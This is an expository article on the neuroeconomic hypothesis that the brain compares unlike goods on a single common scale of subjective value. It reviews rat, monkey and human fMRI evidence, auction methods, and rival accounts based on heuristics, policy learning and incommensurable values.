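# Does the brain value everything on one scale? The common-currency hypothesis of subjective value

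## What the hypothesis claims and how value is measured in the brain

The common-currency hypothesis holds that the brain chooses between unlike things, such as food, goods, money and social rewards, by converting their worth into amounts on one internal scale and comparing the amounts. The hypothesis belongs to neuroeconomics, which since about 2000 has combined economic models of choice with measurements of brain activity. Most of the evidence from people concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, and the ventral striatum, which lies deeper.

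A traveller at a railway station has ten dollars and can buy either a sandwich or a paperback. The sandwich offers calories and salt while the paperback offers a plot, and there is no obvious way to compare them. If the brain used a common currency, it would combine the traveller's hunger, tastes and remaining hours of travel into one number for each option, say 7 for the sandwich and 5 for the book, and the traveller would buy the sandwich. After a meal, the sandwich might drop to 2 while the book stayed at 5, and the traveller would buy the book instead. These numbers are subjective values, which measure how much an option is worth to a particular person at a particular time. They have to be magnitudes and not only ranks, because the traveller may also have to choose between the sandwich and the book plus a coffee, and a ranking of single items does not determine that choice.

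### From utility to a signal in the brain

Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, gave the idea an early mathematical form in 1738. He proposed that people judge a gamble by the utility of its outcomes, or their worth to that person, and that an extra coin adds less utility the richer its owner already is. Some later economists took utility to be an amount of pleasure. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) recounts how economists then moved towards a more cautious notion of utility, inferred from choices alone, because of doubts about whether pleasure could be measured.

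In *On the neural computation of utility*, Shizgal and Conover (1996) applied the idea to the brain, arguing that orderly choice is possible only if the utility of all competing resources lies on a single dimension. Their evidence came from rats that chose between sugar and electrical pulses to the hypothalamus, which rats will work hard to get. A tube carried the sugar solution into the rat's mouth and a drain in the stomach let it out, so the rat did not fill up. When the trains of pulses were short, the rat took the sugar almost every time, but it preferred the stimulation when the trains were longer. One rat worked for trains of 34 and 38 pulses when there was no sugar but passed them up when sugar was available. A fixed rule such as "take the stimulation whenever it is strong enough" would not produce that pattern.

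The two rewards also added up. Shizgal and Conover paired the sugar with a train of 43 pulses and offered a longer train as the alternative. The alternative had needed 48 pulses to draw the rat away from the sugar alone, and it needed 68 to draw the rat away from the pair. A blog post on the experiments, *Shizgal and Conover's 'Orderly choice' argument and evidence* (2013), separates these behavioural results from any claim about mechanism. The rats' choices fit the pattern that a common currency would produce, but this leaves open whether their brains use one. Shizgal and Conover offered a shared neural system as speculation.

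Montague and Berns (2002), in *Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation*, extended the argument to every animal that moves. They argued that an animal needs an "internal currency" to decide whether to chase new prey or go on eating the last kill, and whether to pursue a possible mate or wait for a better one. They proposed that circuits linking the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the area above the eyes, with the striatum support the conversion of different options into this currency. Kable and Glimcher (2009), in *The Neurobiology of Decision*, sketched a two-stage mechanism in which the vmPFC and parts of the striatum value the options, and areas further out in the frontal and parietal lobes make the choice. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, pooled thirteen brain-imaging studies and placed the common scale in a small part of the vmPFC and OFC, which is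 the form of the hypothesis that researchers now mostly discuss.

### Choosing "as if", and choosing because

Economists and neuroscientists mean different things when they say that people maximize value. The economist's claim is formal. In the 1930s Paul Samuelson showed that a person whose choices are consistent behaves as if they assigned a utility to each option and chose the highest. Consistency means, for instance, that someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums does not also prefer plums to apples. The result describes a pattern in the choices without explaining what causes them. It also determines only the order of the utilities. If utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for plums, pears and apples fit the choices, then 1, 10 and 500 fit them equally well, so it makes no sense to say that an apple has three times the utility of a plum. Choices between gambles narrow down the numbers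 further, but the zero and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale.

The neuroscientist makes a mechanistic claim, that a physical quantity in the brain causes the choice. Wu and Glimcher (2018), in *The Emerging Standard Neurobiological Model of Decision Making*, state it in its most literal form. Subjective value is the firing rate of certain neurons, between zero and a thousand impulses per second, and the brain selects the option with the highest rate. A firing rate cannot be the economist's utility, because forty impulses per second is twice twenty, whereas ratios of utility have no meaning. In practice, researchers look for neural signals that rise linearly with a utility estimated from choices. Wu and Glimcher add that if the firing causes the choice, it should agree with the choice, allowing for some randomness, even when a person chooses inconsistently and no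 utility function fits. The mechanistic claim could therefore be true of a quite irrational chooser. Someone whose brain contains no value signal could still satisfy the formal claim.

How would a brain use two such magnitudes? Rangel and Clithero (2014), in *The Computation of Stimulus Values in Simple Choice*, describe a widely used model in which a running total R starts at zero and changes from moment to moment:

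R(next moment) = R(now) + θ × (value of option A − value of option B) + noise

The constant θ sets the speed. When R reaches an upper limit the person takes A, and when it reaches a lower limit the person takes B. The noise explains why people sometimes pick the worse option, and why they do so more often when the two values are close. The hypothesis matters here because the model subtracts one value from the other, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit.

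### The regions and their names

The OFC lies just above the eye sockets, and the vmPFC lies next to it, towards the midline. Researchers draw the border between them loosely. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, note that some papers use the two names as synonyms. The title of the paper on one of the field's best-known experiments places the value signal in the orbitofrontal cortex, but Rangel and Clithero, describing the same result, place it in the vmPFC. The ventral striatum is the lower part of the striatum, which is the main input region for a group of deep nuclei that form a loop with the cortex. The ventral striatum receives a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger that neuroscientists connect with learning from rewards.

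Loose naming matters most when researchers compare evidence from people with evidence from monkeys. The human evidence comes largely from functional MRI (fMRI) and centres on the vmPFC. The monkey evidence comes from electrodes beside single neurons, and the best-known value neurons are in a neighbouring area, the OFC. An fMRI scanner records the BOLD signal, a measure of blood oxygen that follows the combined activity of very many neurons. If half the neurons in a patch fired faster for better options and the other half fired more slowly, electrodes would find value neurons throughout the patch, but the scanner might detect no value signal. The tasks differ too, and Rangel and Clithero warn that most of the monkey experiments have complications that make it hard to say which value computation is taking place. Rat studies are another reason for care, because Stott and Redish report that recordings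 from rat OFC have mostly failed to find an abstract value signal and have instead shown expectations of particular rewards.

### How a value study works

A typical study needs to measure how much each participant values each item. Asking them is easy, but they have no reason to answer carefully. Many laboratories therefore use an auction that the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964 to elicit willingness to pay, the most money a person would give for an item.

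In *The Fox and the Grapes* (2015), participants saw 44 snacks and bid between €0 and €4 for each. At the end they drew a card to pick one snack and rolled dice to set its price. Participants who had bid at least that price bought the snack at the dice price rather than at their bid, and those who had bid less kept the money. Because only one bid counts, participants can make each bid without considering the others. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025), people bid on 20 items and 210 bundles in a day with a single budget of $20, which they did not need to spread across their bids.

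The honest bid is best because the bid determines only whether the person buys, not the price. Suppose a snack is worth $3 to someone and the price can fall anywhere between $0 and $5. Bidding $4 instead of $3 changes the outcome only if the price lands between $3 and $4, in which case the person overpays, while bidding $2 changes it only if the price lands between $2 and $3, in which case the person misses a bargain. If the item is worth v, the bid is b and every price from 0 to P is equally likely, the expected gain is (vb − b²/2)/P, which is largest when b equals v. For the $3 snack, an honest bid earns 90 cents on average, and a bid of $2 or $4 earns 80. Because being a dollar off loses only ten cents on average, people have no motive to misstate a value but also little reason to be precise.

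Next comes the scanner. Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel (2007), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Encodes Willingness to Pay in Everyday Economic Transactions*, scanned hungry people while they bid real money for the right to eat various foods. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across, and records the BOLD signal in each. For every voxel the analyst then fits an equation of this kind:

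BOLD signal = β₀ + β₁ × bid + other predictors + noise

Blood responds several seconds after neurons do, so the analyst first shifts and smooths the bids to match the expected delay. If the slope β₁ for a voxel is reliably above zero across participants, activity there rises with value. Such voxels appear as coloured patches in published brain images. Plassmann and colleagues also included trials in which they told participants how much to bid. In those trials, participants saw food and pressed buttons as before but didn't need to work out its value, which helps to separate valuation from simply seeing tasty food.

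Other studies use ratings of liking instead of bids, or infer the values that best explain participants' choices. Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, describe inferring values from choices as the typical procedure. In all of these designs, the value used in the analysis comes from behaviour. The scan shows where activity rises and falls with that value, and how steeply, but it does not independently measure what the snack was worth. If a participant would happily pay $4 for a snack but bids $2 out of embarrassment, the analysis treats $2 as its value and identifies voxels whose activity varies with the bids.

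A positive slope also doesn't prove that a region computes value, because activity can correlate with value for other reasons. Rangel and Clithero cite an experiment in which neck and jaw muscle activity correlated with the value of the options, presumably because the subjects were aroused or getting ready to move.

### Overlap, shared code and common scale

Suppose a study finds positive slopes for two kinds of reward, snacks and money. Three claims of increasing strength might follow, and researchers often conflate them.

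The weakest evidence for a common currency is overlap, meaning that activity in the same place rises with both the value of snacks and the value of money. Even one voxel contains a great many neurons, so separate populations for food and money could sit side by side in it and produce the same result. The imaging study *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* (2017) therefore describes overlap as consistent with a common currency but "not sufficient to prove it".

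A shared code is a stronger finding. It means that the pattern of activity across many voxels that distinguishes a good snack from a poor one also distinguishes a large sum of money from a small one. Researchers test for it by cross-decoding, in which they train a statistical model to predict value from brain activity during snack trials and then test the model on money trials. Success shows that activity varies with value in at least partly the same way for both kinds of reward, but not that equal values produce equally strong patterns. A model that only sorts high from low within each kind would succeed even if the pattern for snacks were half as strong as the pattern for equally valued money.

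Levy and Glimcher argue that to show the brain has a common currency it can use for trade-offs, one must show that activity is equal whenever a person finds two offers of different kinds equally desirable. Brosch and Sander apply the same idea to prediction, saying that objects that evoke equal activity should be equally desirable.

Imagine someone who is indifferent between one chocolate and $2, and between two chocolates and $4. The exchange rate is two dollars per chocolate. Suppose that the BOLD signal in the vmPFC rises by 0.05 percent for each dollar on offer. On a common scale it must then rise by 0.10 percent for each chocolate, so that two chocolates and $4 both produce 0.20 percent. The exchange-rate test compares the two ratios:

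slope per chocolate ÷ slope per dollar = dollars the person will trade for one chocolate

Now suppose that the measured slope is only 0.06 percent per chocolate. Both slopes are still positive, so there is overlap, and cross-decoding might well work. But the ratio of the slopes puts a chocolate at $1.20, while the person values it at $2. Someone who chose by comparing these signals would take $1.50 over a chocolate, and this person would not. The signals therefore don't put money and chocolate on a common scale, at least in this region and as the scanner measures it.

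Matching ratios are not enough to satisfy Levy and Glimcher's condition either. If the sight of any food added a fixed 0.10 percent to the signal, the slopes could have the right ratio while two chocolates produced 0.30 percent and $4 produced 0.20. Equal activity requires the same starting point as well as the right slopes, and the BOLD signal has no natural zero. The simple ratio also assumes that the tenth chocolate is worth as much as the first. If it isn't, the analyst has to estimate how the value of each additional chocolate changes before making any comparison.

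*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, a review of research on eating, describes reward values as being on a common scale but not in a common currency, because the brain must also keep track of which reward is which to select the action that obtains it. As evidence of a common scale, the review cites a scan in which a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced OFC activations in the same range. Levy and Glimcher's condition concerns only how much activity equally desirable offers produce, so signals for a reward's identity are compatible with a common scale. But activations in the same range don't establish that this condition is met, because two rewards can each produce weak to strong activity even if equally preferred amounts of them produce different levels.

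Differences between people make the exchange-rate test stronger. Someone who would trade a chocolate for $3 should have a chocolate slope three times as steep as their money slope, while someone who would trade it for 50 cents should have a chocolate slope half as steep. In 2012, Levy and Glimcher cited two experiments that had made this comparison, one with money and pictures of attractive faces, the other with money and food.

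## The theoretical argument over whether choice needs a common scale

People make mostly orderly trade-offs among food, money, safety and company, and it is hard to see how they could do so without placing all of these on one scale. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this the "How else?" argument. Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, reviews theorists who hold that options must share a scale even to count as competing, and Stott and Redish describe a single scale as mathematically necessary for internally consistent choice. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* assumes from the start that the brain needs such a scale to compare an ice cream with a magazine. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* that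 current models of decision-making consistently treat the computation of value as a prerequisite for choice.

### Counting the rules

A brain with no common scale that stored a separate preference for every pair of goods would need n(n − 1)/2 preferences for n goods, or 45 for ten goods and 4,950 for a hundred. If each of the hundred goods came in ten sizes, there would be 1,000 options and 499,500 pairs. Twenty goods, each either in the basket or out of it, make 1,048,575 non-empty baskets and about 550 billion pairs of baskets. With a common scale, the brain needs only one number per option, and if the values of goods add up, twenty numbers cover all the baskets.

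The list would also be hard to keep up to date. If oysters make someone ill, a brain with a common scale only has to lower the value of oysters, but a brain that stores a preference for every pair of a hundred goods has to revise the 99 that involve oysters. Hunger and thirst change many preferences at once, several times a day.

This count shows that the brain needs something more compact than a list of pairs, but not that it needs magnitudes. A plain ranking of 1,000 options has only 1,000 places and contains no cycles. The case for magnitudes rests on bundles and trade-offs, such as the traveller's choice of either a sandwich or a book with a coffee. Economists built much of their theory without magnitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how Vilfredo Pareto restricted social scientists to ordinal comparisons, and how John Hicks and Roy Allen argued in 1934 for entirely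 excluding cardinal utility, the kind with magnitudes.

*The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett 2018) makes a more careful version of the argument, based on efficiency. It considers an animal that can drink where there are few predators or eat somewhere riskier. The animal could follow a fixed order of priorities in which any gain in safety outranks any amount of food, but then it would pass up a large meal to avoid a trivial risk. It also could not count everything in calories, because the scarce resource is sometimes water or time, so the unit has to be more abstract than any of the things it compares. Spurrett concludes only that a common scale *could* solve the animal's problem, where Shizgal and Conover had written "must". Because representing values takes resources, Spurrett expects evolution to have produced a patchwork, such as a fine ranking of foods alongside a crude switch between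 foraging and fleeing.

An animal can behave as if it were maximizing a single quantity without representing that quantity. Sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they run into, including other slugs' eggs, but they do not eat their own while laying them. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, explains that the slug releases a hormone during laying that stops its mouth from moving. An observer could describe the slug as maximizing its offspring, although nothing in the slug represents what an egg is worth. Spurrett calls a quantity that fits the pattern of behaviour an ultimate currency. The common-currency hypothesis needs what Spurrett calls a proximal currency, one that the animal's own decision process uses.

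### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that people can work out values when they have to, but deny that they do so by default. By value they mean a cardinal quantity that belongs to an option on its own and not only in comparison with others. They argue that someone choosing between an orange and a car needs no such quantity, because a very thirsty person wants the orange and a person with somewhere to go wants the car. Close choices don't support the hypothesis either. Shoppers spend longer choosing between brands of tuna than the saving could justify, given what they earn per hour, and a brain that routinely converted time and money into one currency would not make that mistake.

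Much of Hayden and Niv's case rests on heuristics, shortcuts that ignore some of the information. A person using the priority heuristic compares apartments on the most important attribute, say rent, and takes the cheaper one if the difference is large enough. Otherwise, the person moves on to the next attribute, without ever giving an apartment an overall score. Hayden and Niv point out that this procedure reproduces several famous departures from expected-utility theory, including some cyclic preferences. They also cite laboratory studies in which people chose which facts to uncover. Participants tended to compare all the options on one attribute before turning to the next, whereas someone computing an overall value would be expected to finish one option first.

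A system that works this way can still contain quantities that correlate with value. Hayden and Niv's example is a swarm of honeybees looking for a home. Possible sites differ on about twenty dimensions, and each scout samples only three or four of them, inaccurately. If a site seems good enough, the scout signals its quality to the others, and support builds for competing sites until one wins. Better sites would have more supporters, even though no bee had worked out what any site was worth overall.

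Hayden and Niv also draw on the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who argued that people construct preferences when asked for them. If people consulted a single stored value, different ways of measuring it should agree, but they do not. For example, a person may choose a safe bet over a long shot yet demand a higher price to give up the long shot. This is strong evidence against stored values but weaker evidence against a common scale, because the brain could place options on one scale afresh each time, in positions that depend partly on how the question is worded.

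### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

Hayden and Niv's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. Some reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each action and pick the action with the highest value. Others directly learn a policy, a set of tendencies to act. In the actor-critic algorithm, which some neuroscientists think the basal ganglia implement, a "critic" learns to predict how much reward a situation as a whole will bring. An "actor" holds a weight for each action, and raises it when the action brings more reward than the critic predicted or lowers it when the action brings less.

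Suppose four actions pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. At first an animal tries them equally often, so the critic's estimate approaches the average, 2.25 drops. The 1-drop action pays 1.25 less than this estimate and the 2-drop action 0.25 less, so the actor lowers the weights of both. Each 3-drop action pays 0.75 more, so the actor raises its weight. As the animal shifts towards these two actions, the critic's estimate climbs towards 3. Until the estimate reaches 3, each reward strengthens whichever of the two the animal picked, so an early run of choices can turn one of them into a habit. Hayden and Niv note that the weights may end at 0, 0, 1 and 0.

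These weights are optimal, since the animal gets three drops every time. But they no longer distinguish the unused action that gives three drops from the one that gives a single drop. The critic's number can't distinguish them either, because it applies to the situation as a whole. If the habitual action became unavailable, an animal that had stored values would go straight to the other three-drop action, while an animal with only the weights would have no reason to prefer it and would have to learn again.

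Hayden and Niv cite two experiments as evidence that brains learn this way. In the first, by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw (2011), people saw the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. Their behaviour and brain signals suggested that they adjusted the two options in opposite directions after each result, as they would if they were learning a relative tendency to choose one over the other. In the second, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When participants later had to choose between the option that won less often and the one that lost less often, they tended to choose the one that lost less often. Hayden and Niv argue that value learning cannot explain this choice. However, a learner who valued each option relative to the average of its own pair would make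 the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against values on a fixed scale than against values of any kind.

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) compared value learning with policy learning more directly. It fitted a model of each, with the same number of adjustable parameters, to the behaviour of nine mice learning that a cue predicted a delayed reward. The policy-learning model fitted significantly better. This supports policy learning as a real mechanism, but the mice weren't choosing between unlike goods, so the result doesn't show how far policy learning extends to the choices that the common-currency hypothesis was meant to explain.

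### Sripada's reply

Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, accepts much of this but argues that the critics have attacked too simple a hypothesis. The critics assume that a common currency must give each option a value at the moment of decision. In Sripada's view, a currency can also operate during learning.

Policy-gradient algorithms, the main family of methods that learn policies directly, show how. The agent acts for a while, adds up the reward and adjusts its weights. In a simple version the rule is:

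change in weight = learning rate × (total reward − usual reward) × (direction that makes the action more likely)

In reinforcement learning, the total reward has to be a single number. Suppose a forager's trip yields berries worth +5 and an encounter with a snake worth −3. The total is 2, and if trips usually yield 1, the forager becomes more likely to go that way again. If its brain recorded five units of nourishment and three of danger with no exchange rate between them, the learning rule would not determine whether to strengthen or weaken the action. The total reward therefore acts as a currency, because it has magnitudes, combines unlike goods, and lets the agent compare courses of action. Sripada concludes that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use a common currency and that some use it only while learning.

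Hayden and Niv had already conceded part of the point, writing that reinforcement-learning models presuppose a common currency for adding up rewards, although the models need not make those values consistent in the way economists require. Sripada also argues that an optimal policy carries information about value because following it maximizes expected value. This is true, but the information is limited. Policy weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 indicate that no action beats the third, but not how good that action is or how far behind the others are.

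A common currency can also be used to choose between decision systems, rather than between options. Suppose a planning system in the brain values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system favors B without assigning it a value that could be compared with the 12. Sripada proposes that the brain can instead compare the systems themselves, based on how accurate, fast and effortful each has been. Say planning finds the better option 90 percent of the time and habit 70 percent, and planning takes effort worth $1. Planning is then worthwhile when a good choice earns $10 (an expected $8 against $7) but not when it earns $2 ($0.80 against $1.40). Experiments by Wouter Kool, Samuel Gershman and Fiery Cushman fit this account. Higher stakes made people plan more, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. If people simply thought harder whenever more money was at stake, they would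 have planned more in both kinds of task.

Sripada treats heuristics in the same way. People switch heuristics to suit the problem, and Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths found that a model in which people learn the value of each strategy explained this switching better than three simpler models. On this account, people choose a heuristic based on its value and then use it to choose an option. Sripada concedes that in such cases they do not choose among the options directly on the basis of value.

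The remaining distinction, between a mechanistic currency and an axiomatic one, corresponds to the difference between the neuroscientist's claim and the economist's. Sripada uses it to explain how someone with a common currency can still choose inconsistently, as in the similarity effect. Suppose candidate A has the better personality, candidate B works harder, and employers are evenly split between them. Then a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, applies. In decision field theory, a model in which attention shifts between attributes while evidence builds up for each option, B is still chosen when attention dwells on work ethic, but A and S now split the choices based on personality. The shares change from 50% each for A and B to roughly 25% for A, 25% for S and 50% for B. Adding S has changed the ratio between A and B, which no fixed pair of utilities would allow, even though the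 model adds up value on a single dimension throughout.

These refinements preserve the claim that brains need a common currency somewhere, but they weaken what the hypothesis predicts about the moment of choice. If the currency operates only during learning, the vmPFC might not contain any option values while a person decides. If it arbitrates between systems, activity there might track the value of thinking carefully rather than the value of the sandwich. And a mechanistic currency may give the same sandwich a different value on a different menu. Levy and Glimcher's version, in which equally desirable offers produce equal activity, makes a much riskier prediction than Sripada's and is therefore easier to test.

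Sripada denies that the wider view is unfalsifiable, arguing that each proposed mechanism might not exist and that the view would be false if all or most of them didn't. That is a fair answer for the view as a whole, but it also means that clear evidence against one mechanism would not refute the view. Sripada still defends the idea that options have values at the moment of choice across many domains, partly based on brain imaging, and that part of the position can be tested in the same ways as Levy and Glimcher's.

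### Values without an exchange rate

Hayden and Niv object to the idea that people routinely compute a common value. Walasek and Brown go further and argue that in many everyday choices there is no common value to compute. In their account, people compare things only by a "covering value", a standard that suits the context, such as quality as a teacher. Two covering values are incommensurable if there is no higher standard for comparing them.

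Walasek and Brown's main example is a university appointment. Candidate A has an h-index of 62, meaning that 62 of the candidate's papers have at least 62 citations each, and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. A is the better researcher and B is the better teacher. To weigh research against teaching, the selectors would need to know whether one teaching point is worth more or less than about 7.3 h-index points, the rate at which the candidates tie. A common currency would supply the answer, but Walasek and Brown deny that the selectors have anything in their heads that could supply it. They conclude that selectors who consider only this pair must decide on either research or teaching alone.

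People can still make trade-offs within a covering value, such as teaching ability. If one standard deviation of extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 and one of conscientiousness improves it by 0.4, a very outgoing candidate can make up for being a little careless. The same traits would need different weights for research, and no fact relates one set of weights to the other. Walasek and Brown use this to explain preference reversals. A person who wants sorbet when thirsty and fries when hungry is not being inconsistent, because the relevant covering value has changed.

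If they are right, the brain has little use for magnitudes. Selectors who care only about research need to know that A is ahead, but not by how much. The size of the lead would matter if they could weigh research against teaching, but by assumption they can't. Walasek and Brown point to an existing model based on ranks, decision by sampling, in which people judge an amount by its rank among others that come to mind. Someone who thinks of eight other incomes, two of them lower than their own, places theirs at 2/8, or 0.25.

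Choosing by ranks has a price, as three apartments show. The table puts them in order on each attribute.

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 |
| Rent | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 1 |
| Location | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 |

Apartment 1 beats apartment 2 on location and size, apartment 2 beats apartment 3 on location and rent, and apartment 3 beats apartment 1 on rent and size. A person who goes by the majority of attributes therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Walasek and Brown treat attributes as voters, who can produce the same circular preference when each ranks three candidates.

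In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three conditions: an option that everyone prefers to another must rank above it, the order of two options must not depend on a third, and no single voter may always decide the result. A person who chooses apartments by location alone avoids the circle but violates the third condition, because location always determines the result.

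Walasek and Brown also show how ranks produce a reversal. They add four attributes, two with the same pattern as location, one with the same pattern as rent and one with the same pattern as size. With 1 as the best rank, the ranks add up to 13 for apartment 1, 14 for apartment 2 and 15 for apartment 3, so apartment 1 wins with the lowest total. If apartment 2 is withdrawn, apartment 3 wins because it beats apartment 1 on four of the seven attributes.

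There is less direct evidence for incommensurability than there is theory. Walasek and Brown describe experiments in which people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Some participants could answer that they were indifferent or that they "cannot compare" the two, and they answered "cannot compare" almost 20 percent of the time. Walasek and Brown also cite a finding that how much people pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available, which would be odd if pain and money had a stable rate of exchange.

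### What a defender can answer

Arrow's theorem describes what follows if the brain has only ranks, but it does not show that this is the case. Walasek and Brown themselves note that the paradoxes can disappear once magnitudes are available. Inconsistent choices do not settle whether the brain has a common scale, because decision field theory produces reversals from one. "Cannot compare" answers do not settle it either, because a person who has a common scale but is very unsure where two apartments fall on it might say the same thing.

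The psychologist Jonathan Baron offers a case in which people plainly can compare options. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection can take a treatment that raises the probability of miscarriage by 0.00001, and she accepts without hesitation. Walasek and Brown reply that a rule with no trade-off, such as one that ignores very small differences, could give the same answer. They are right about this case, but such a rule has more difficulty when both options vary by degrees. Once the sugar came with some stimulation of its own, Shizgal and Conover's rat required a longer train of pulses to give it up, and a ranking alone does not predict how much longer the train should be.

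The rank-based account also doesn't explain what determines whether the selectors use research or teaching when both matter. Simple heuristics usually assume an order of importance, and Walasek and Brown acknowledge that in matters of preference this order would require a higher value. They suppose that the order arises in some other way but don't say how. Sripada's currency for choosing between strategies would explain the choice, but it would bring back a common scale one level up.

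Walasek and Brown challenge the brain evidence by arguing that a value-free rule can imitate a value-based one. If people choose based on whichever attribute varies most between the options, their choices often look as if they had maximized utility, and brain activity could then correlate with a utility that nobody computed. The rule's critics pointed out that it needs options that share attributes. It may explain a choice between two gambles, but it gives no way to choose between a sandwich and a paperback, which is the kind of choice that motivated the common-currency hypothesis.

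The "how else?" argument therefore doesn't prove that choice needs a common scale, since heuristics and learned policies can also produce choices. It still gives some support for a common scale in new choices between unlike goods in varying amounts, where heuristics and learned policies are least useful.

### Predictions for brain studies

Researchers could turn the juice example into an experiment by training an animal to always take the same one of the two 3-drop actions, then recording from its brain when each action is available. A signal for the value of options should be equally strong for both actions, while a signal for policy should separate them as sharply as it separates the best action from the worst. Ordinary experiments rarely allow this comparison, because subjects usually tend to choose the more valuable option.

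Zheng and colleagues distinguish the value of an option from the difference in value between two options. Many studies offer a gamble against a safe alternative worth nothing, so the gamble's value equals the difference. A brain region that responds to this quantity might represent the gamble's value before any comparison, as the hypothesis requires, or the result of a comparison already made. To separate these possibilities, a study must use two options with nonzero values that vary independently.

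Walasek and Brown's account implies that brain activity should track how options rank, not how far apart they are. If candidate B's teaching rating rises from 7 to 9 while the other candidates stay the same, B's rank does not change, so a rank signal should stay the same while a value signal should grow. Their account also implies that the exchange-rate test should fail for goods that serve different covering values, or give a rate that shifts when the experimenter tells people what to care about.

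Hayden and Niv say a value signal should add up when rewards are combined and stay the same when preferences change but worth does not. Experimenters can change people's preferences by training them to respond to certain items without rewarding them, and Hayden and Niv report that OFC activity changes too. They take this as evidence that the OFC tracks preference rather than worth. A defender of the common-currency hypothesis can reply that the training changed what the items were worth to those people, which is hard to disprove without a measure of value that is independent of behaviour.

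A common currency used only for learning should appear when rewards arrive, rather than before the choice. If someone values a sum of money and a drink of juice equally, and both are equally surprising, they should produce equal learning signals on delivery, whatever the vmPFC does beforehand. Hayden and Niv could accept that result. They would find it much harder to explain equal vmPFC activity for two different kinds of goods before the person had ever chosen between them.

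## Brain scans of people valuing food, goods and money

Plassmann and colleagues found a region where activity rose with people's bids for food, but that region might not respond to the value of anything else. Chib and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, therefore scanned people while they made real purchasing decisions about food, small non-food items and gambles for money. For each kind of good, they looked for areas where the BOLD signal rose with its value to the participant. The signal in one area of the vmPFC rose with value for all three kinds.

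Mallio, Buoso and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, report that participants in this experiment valued the three kinds of goods about equally. That makes the comparison fair, since a region could hardly show a slope for trinkets if every trinket were worth five cents. But it also leaves unclear whether a signal tracks dollars or only an item's value relative to others of its kind. If snacks and gambles both ranged in value from nothing to $4, either signal would run from low to high across each range. An experimenter could separate the two by offering gambles worth up to $40 alongside the same snacks. A relative signal would then be as strong for a $4 snack as for a $40 gamble.

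Chib and colleagues took their result as evidence that the brain encodes a common currency. They found overlap, which doesn't establish a common scale, because activity in one area can rise with the value of each kind of good but at different rates.

### Overlap in juice, money and books

Kim and colleagues, in *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards* (2010), instead studied people while they were expecting a reward. Participants chose actions that could win or lose money, or that could bring either apple juice or an unpleasant salty taste. In the vmPFC, activity rose with the expected value of both money and juice, in areas that partly overlapped. In the right anterior insula, a fold of cortex on the side of the brain, activity fell as the expected reward rose, again for both. They consider both results consistent with a common currency. But the insula overlap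 doesn't require one, since a region that tracked how much someone dreaded losing money or tasting salt would show the same pattern.

Kim and colleagues found this overlap in the group average, which is weaker evidence than finding it in each person. If the juice area lay six millimetres in front of the money area in half the participants and six millimetres behind it in the other half, averaging their scans would produce two broad patches in the same place, even if the two areas did not overlap in any participant.

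In *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* (2019), Motoki, Sugiura and Kawashima compared books that people buy for pleasure with books they buy because they are useful. They scanned 34 people and excluded seven, four for moving their heads too much and three for bidding nothing on almost all the books of one kind. The remaining 27 bid 0, 150, 300 or 450 yen on each of 152 books. The researchers had predicted overlap between the two kinds of book in both the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, and they report it in the ventral striatum. When the same people looked at the same covers but only had to add up the people and title lines on each, there was no significant overlap.

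Motoki and colleagues conclude that the value behind purchases has a single dimension. Overlapping brain activity is not strong enough evidence for that, and the study compared two sorts of book, which are much more alike than a sandwich and a gamble. The bids were also a coarse measure of value. The books cost between 500 and 1,000 yen, but a participant who would have paid 500 yen for one book and 1,000 for another had to bid 450 for both.

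### Taste and warmth

Grabenhorst, De Souza and colleagues (2010), in *A common neural scale for the subjective pleasantness of different primary rewards*, compared the sizes of the brain's responses as well as their locations. They gave people tastes in the mouth and warmth on the hand, and related activity to how pleasant people found each one, which gives a straight line for each reward. If the two lines have the same slope and intercept (the activity at a rating of zero), a taste and a warm sensation with the same rating produce the same activity. They first compared two separate experiments on different people, then tested both rewards in the same people. When the same people received both, activity in the same voxels of the ventral prefrontal cortex followed the pleasantness of each reward, and the two lines had very similar slopes and intercepts. They also present evidence that the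 region was not simply combining information from two senses or responding to whatever was most noticeable.

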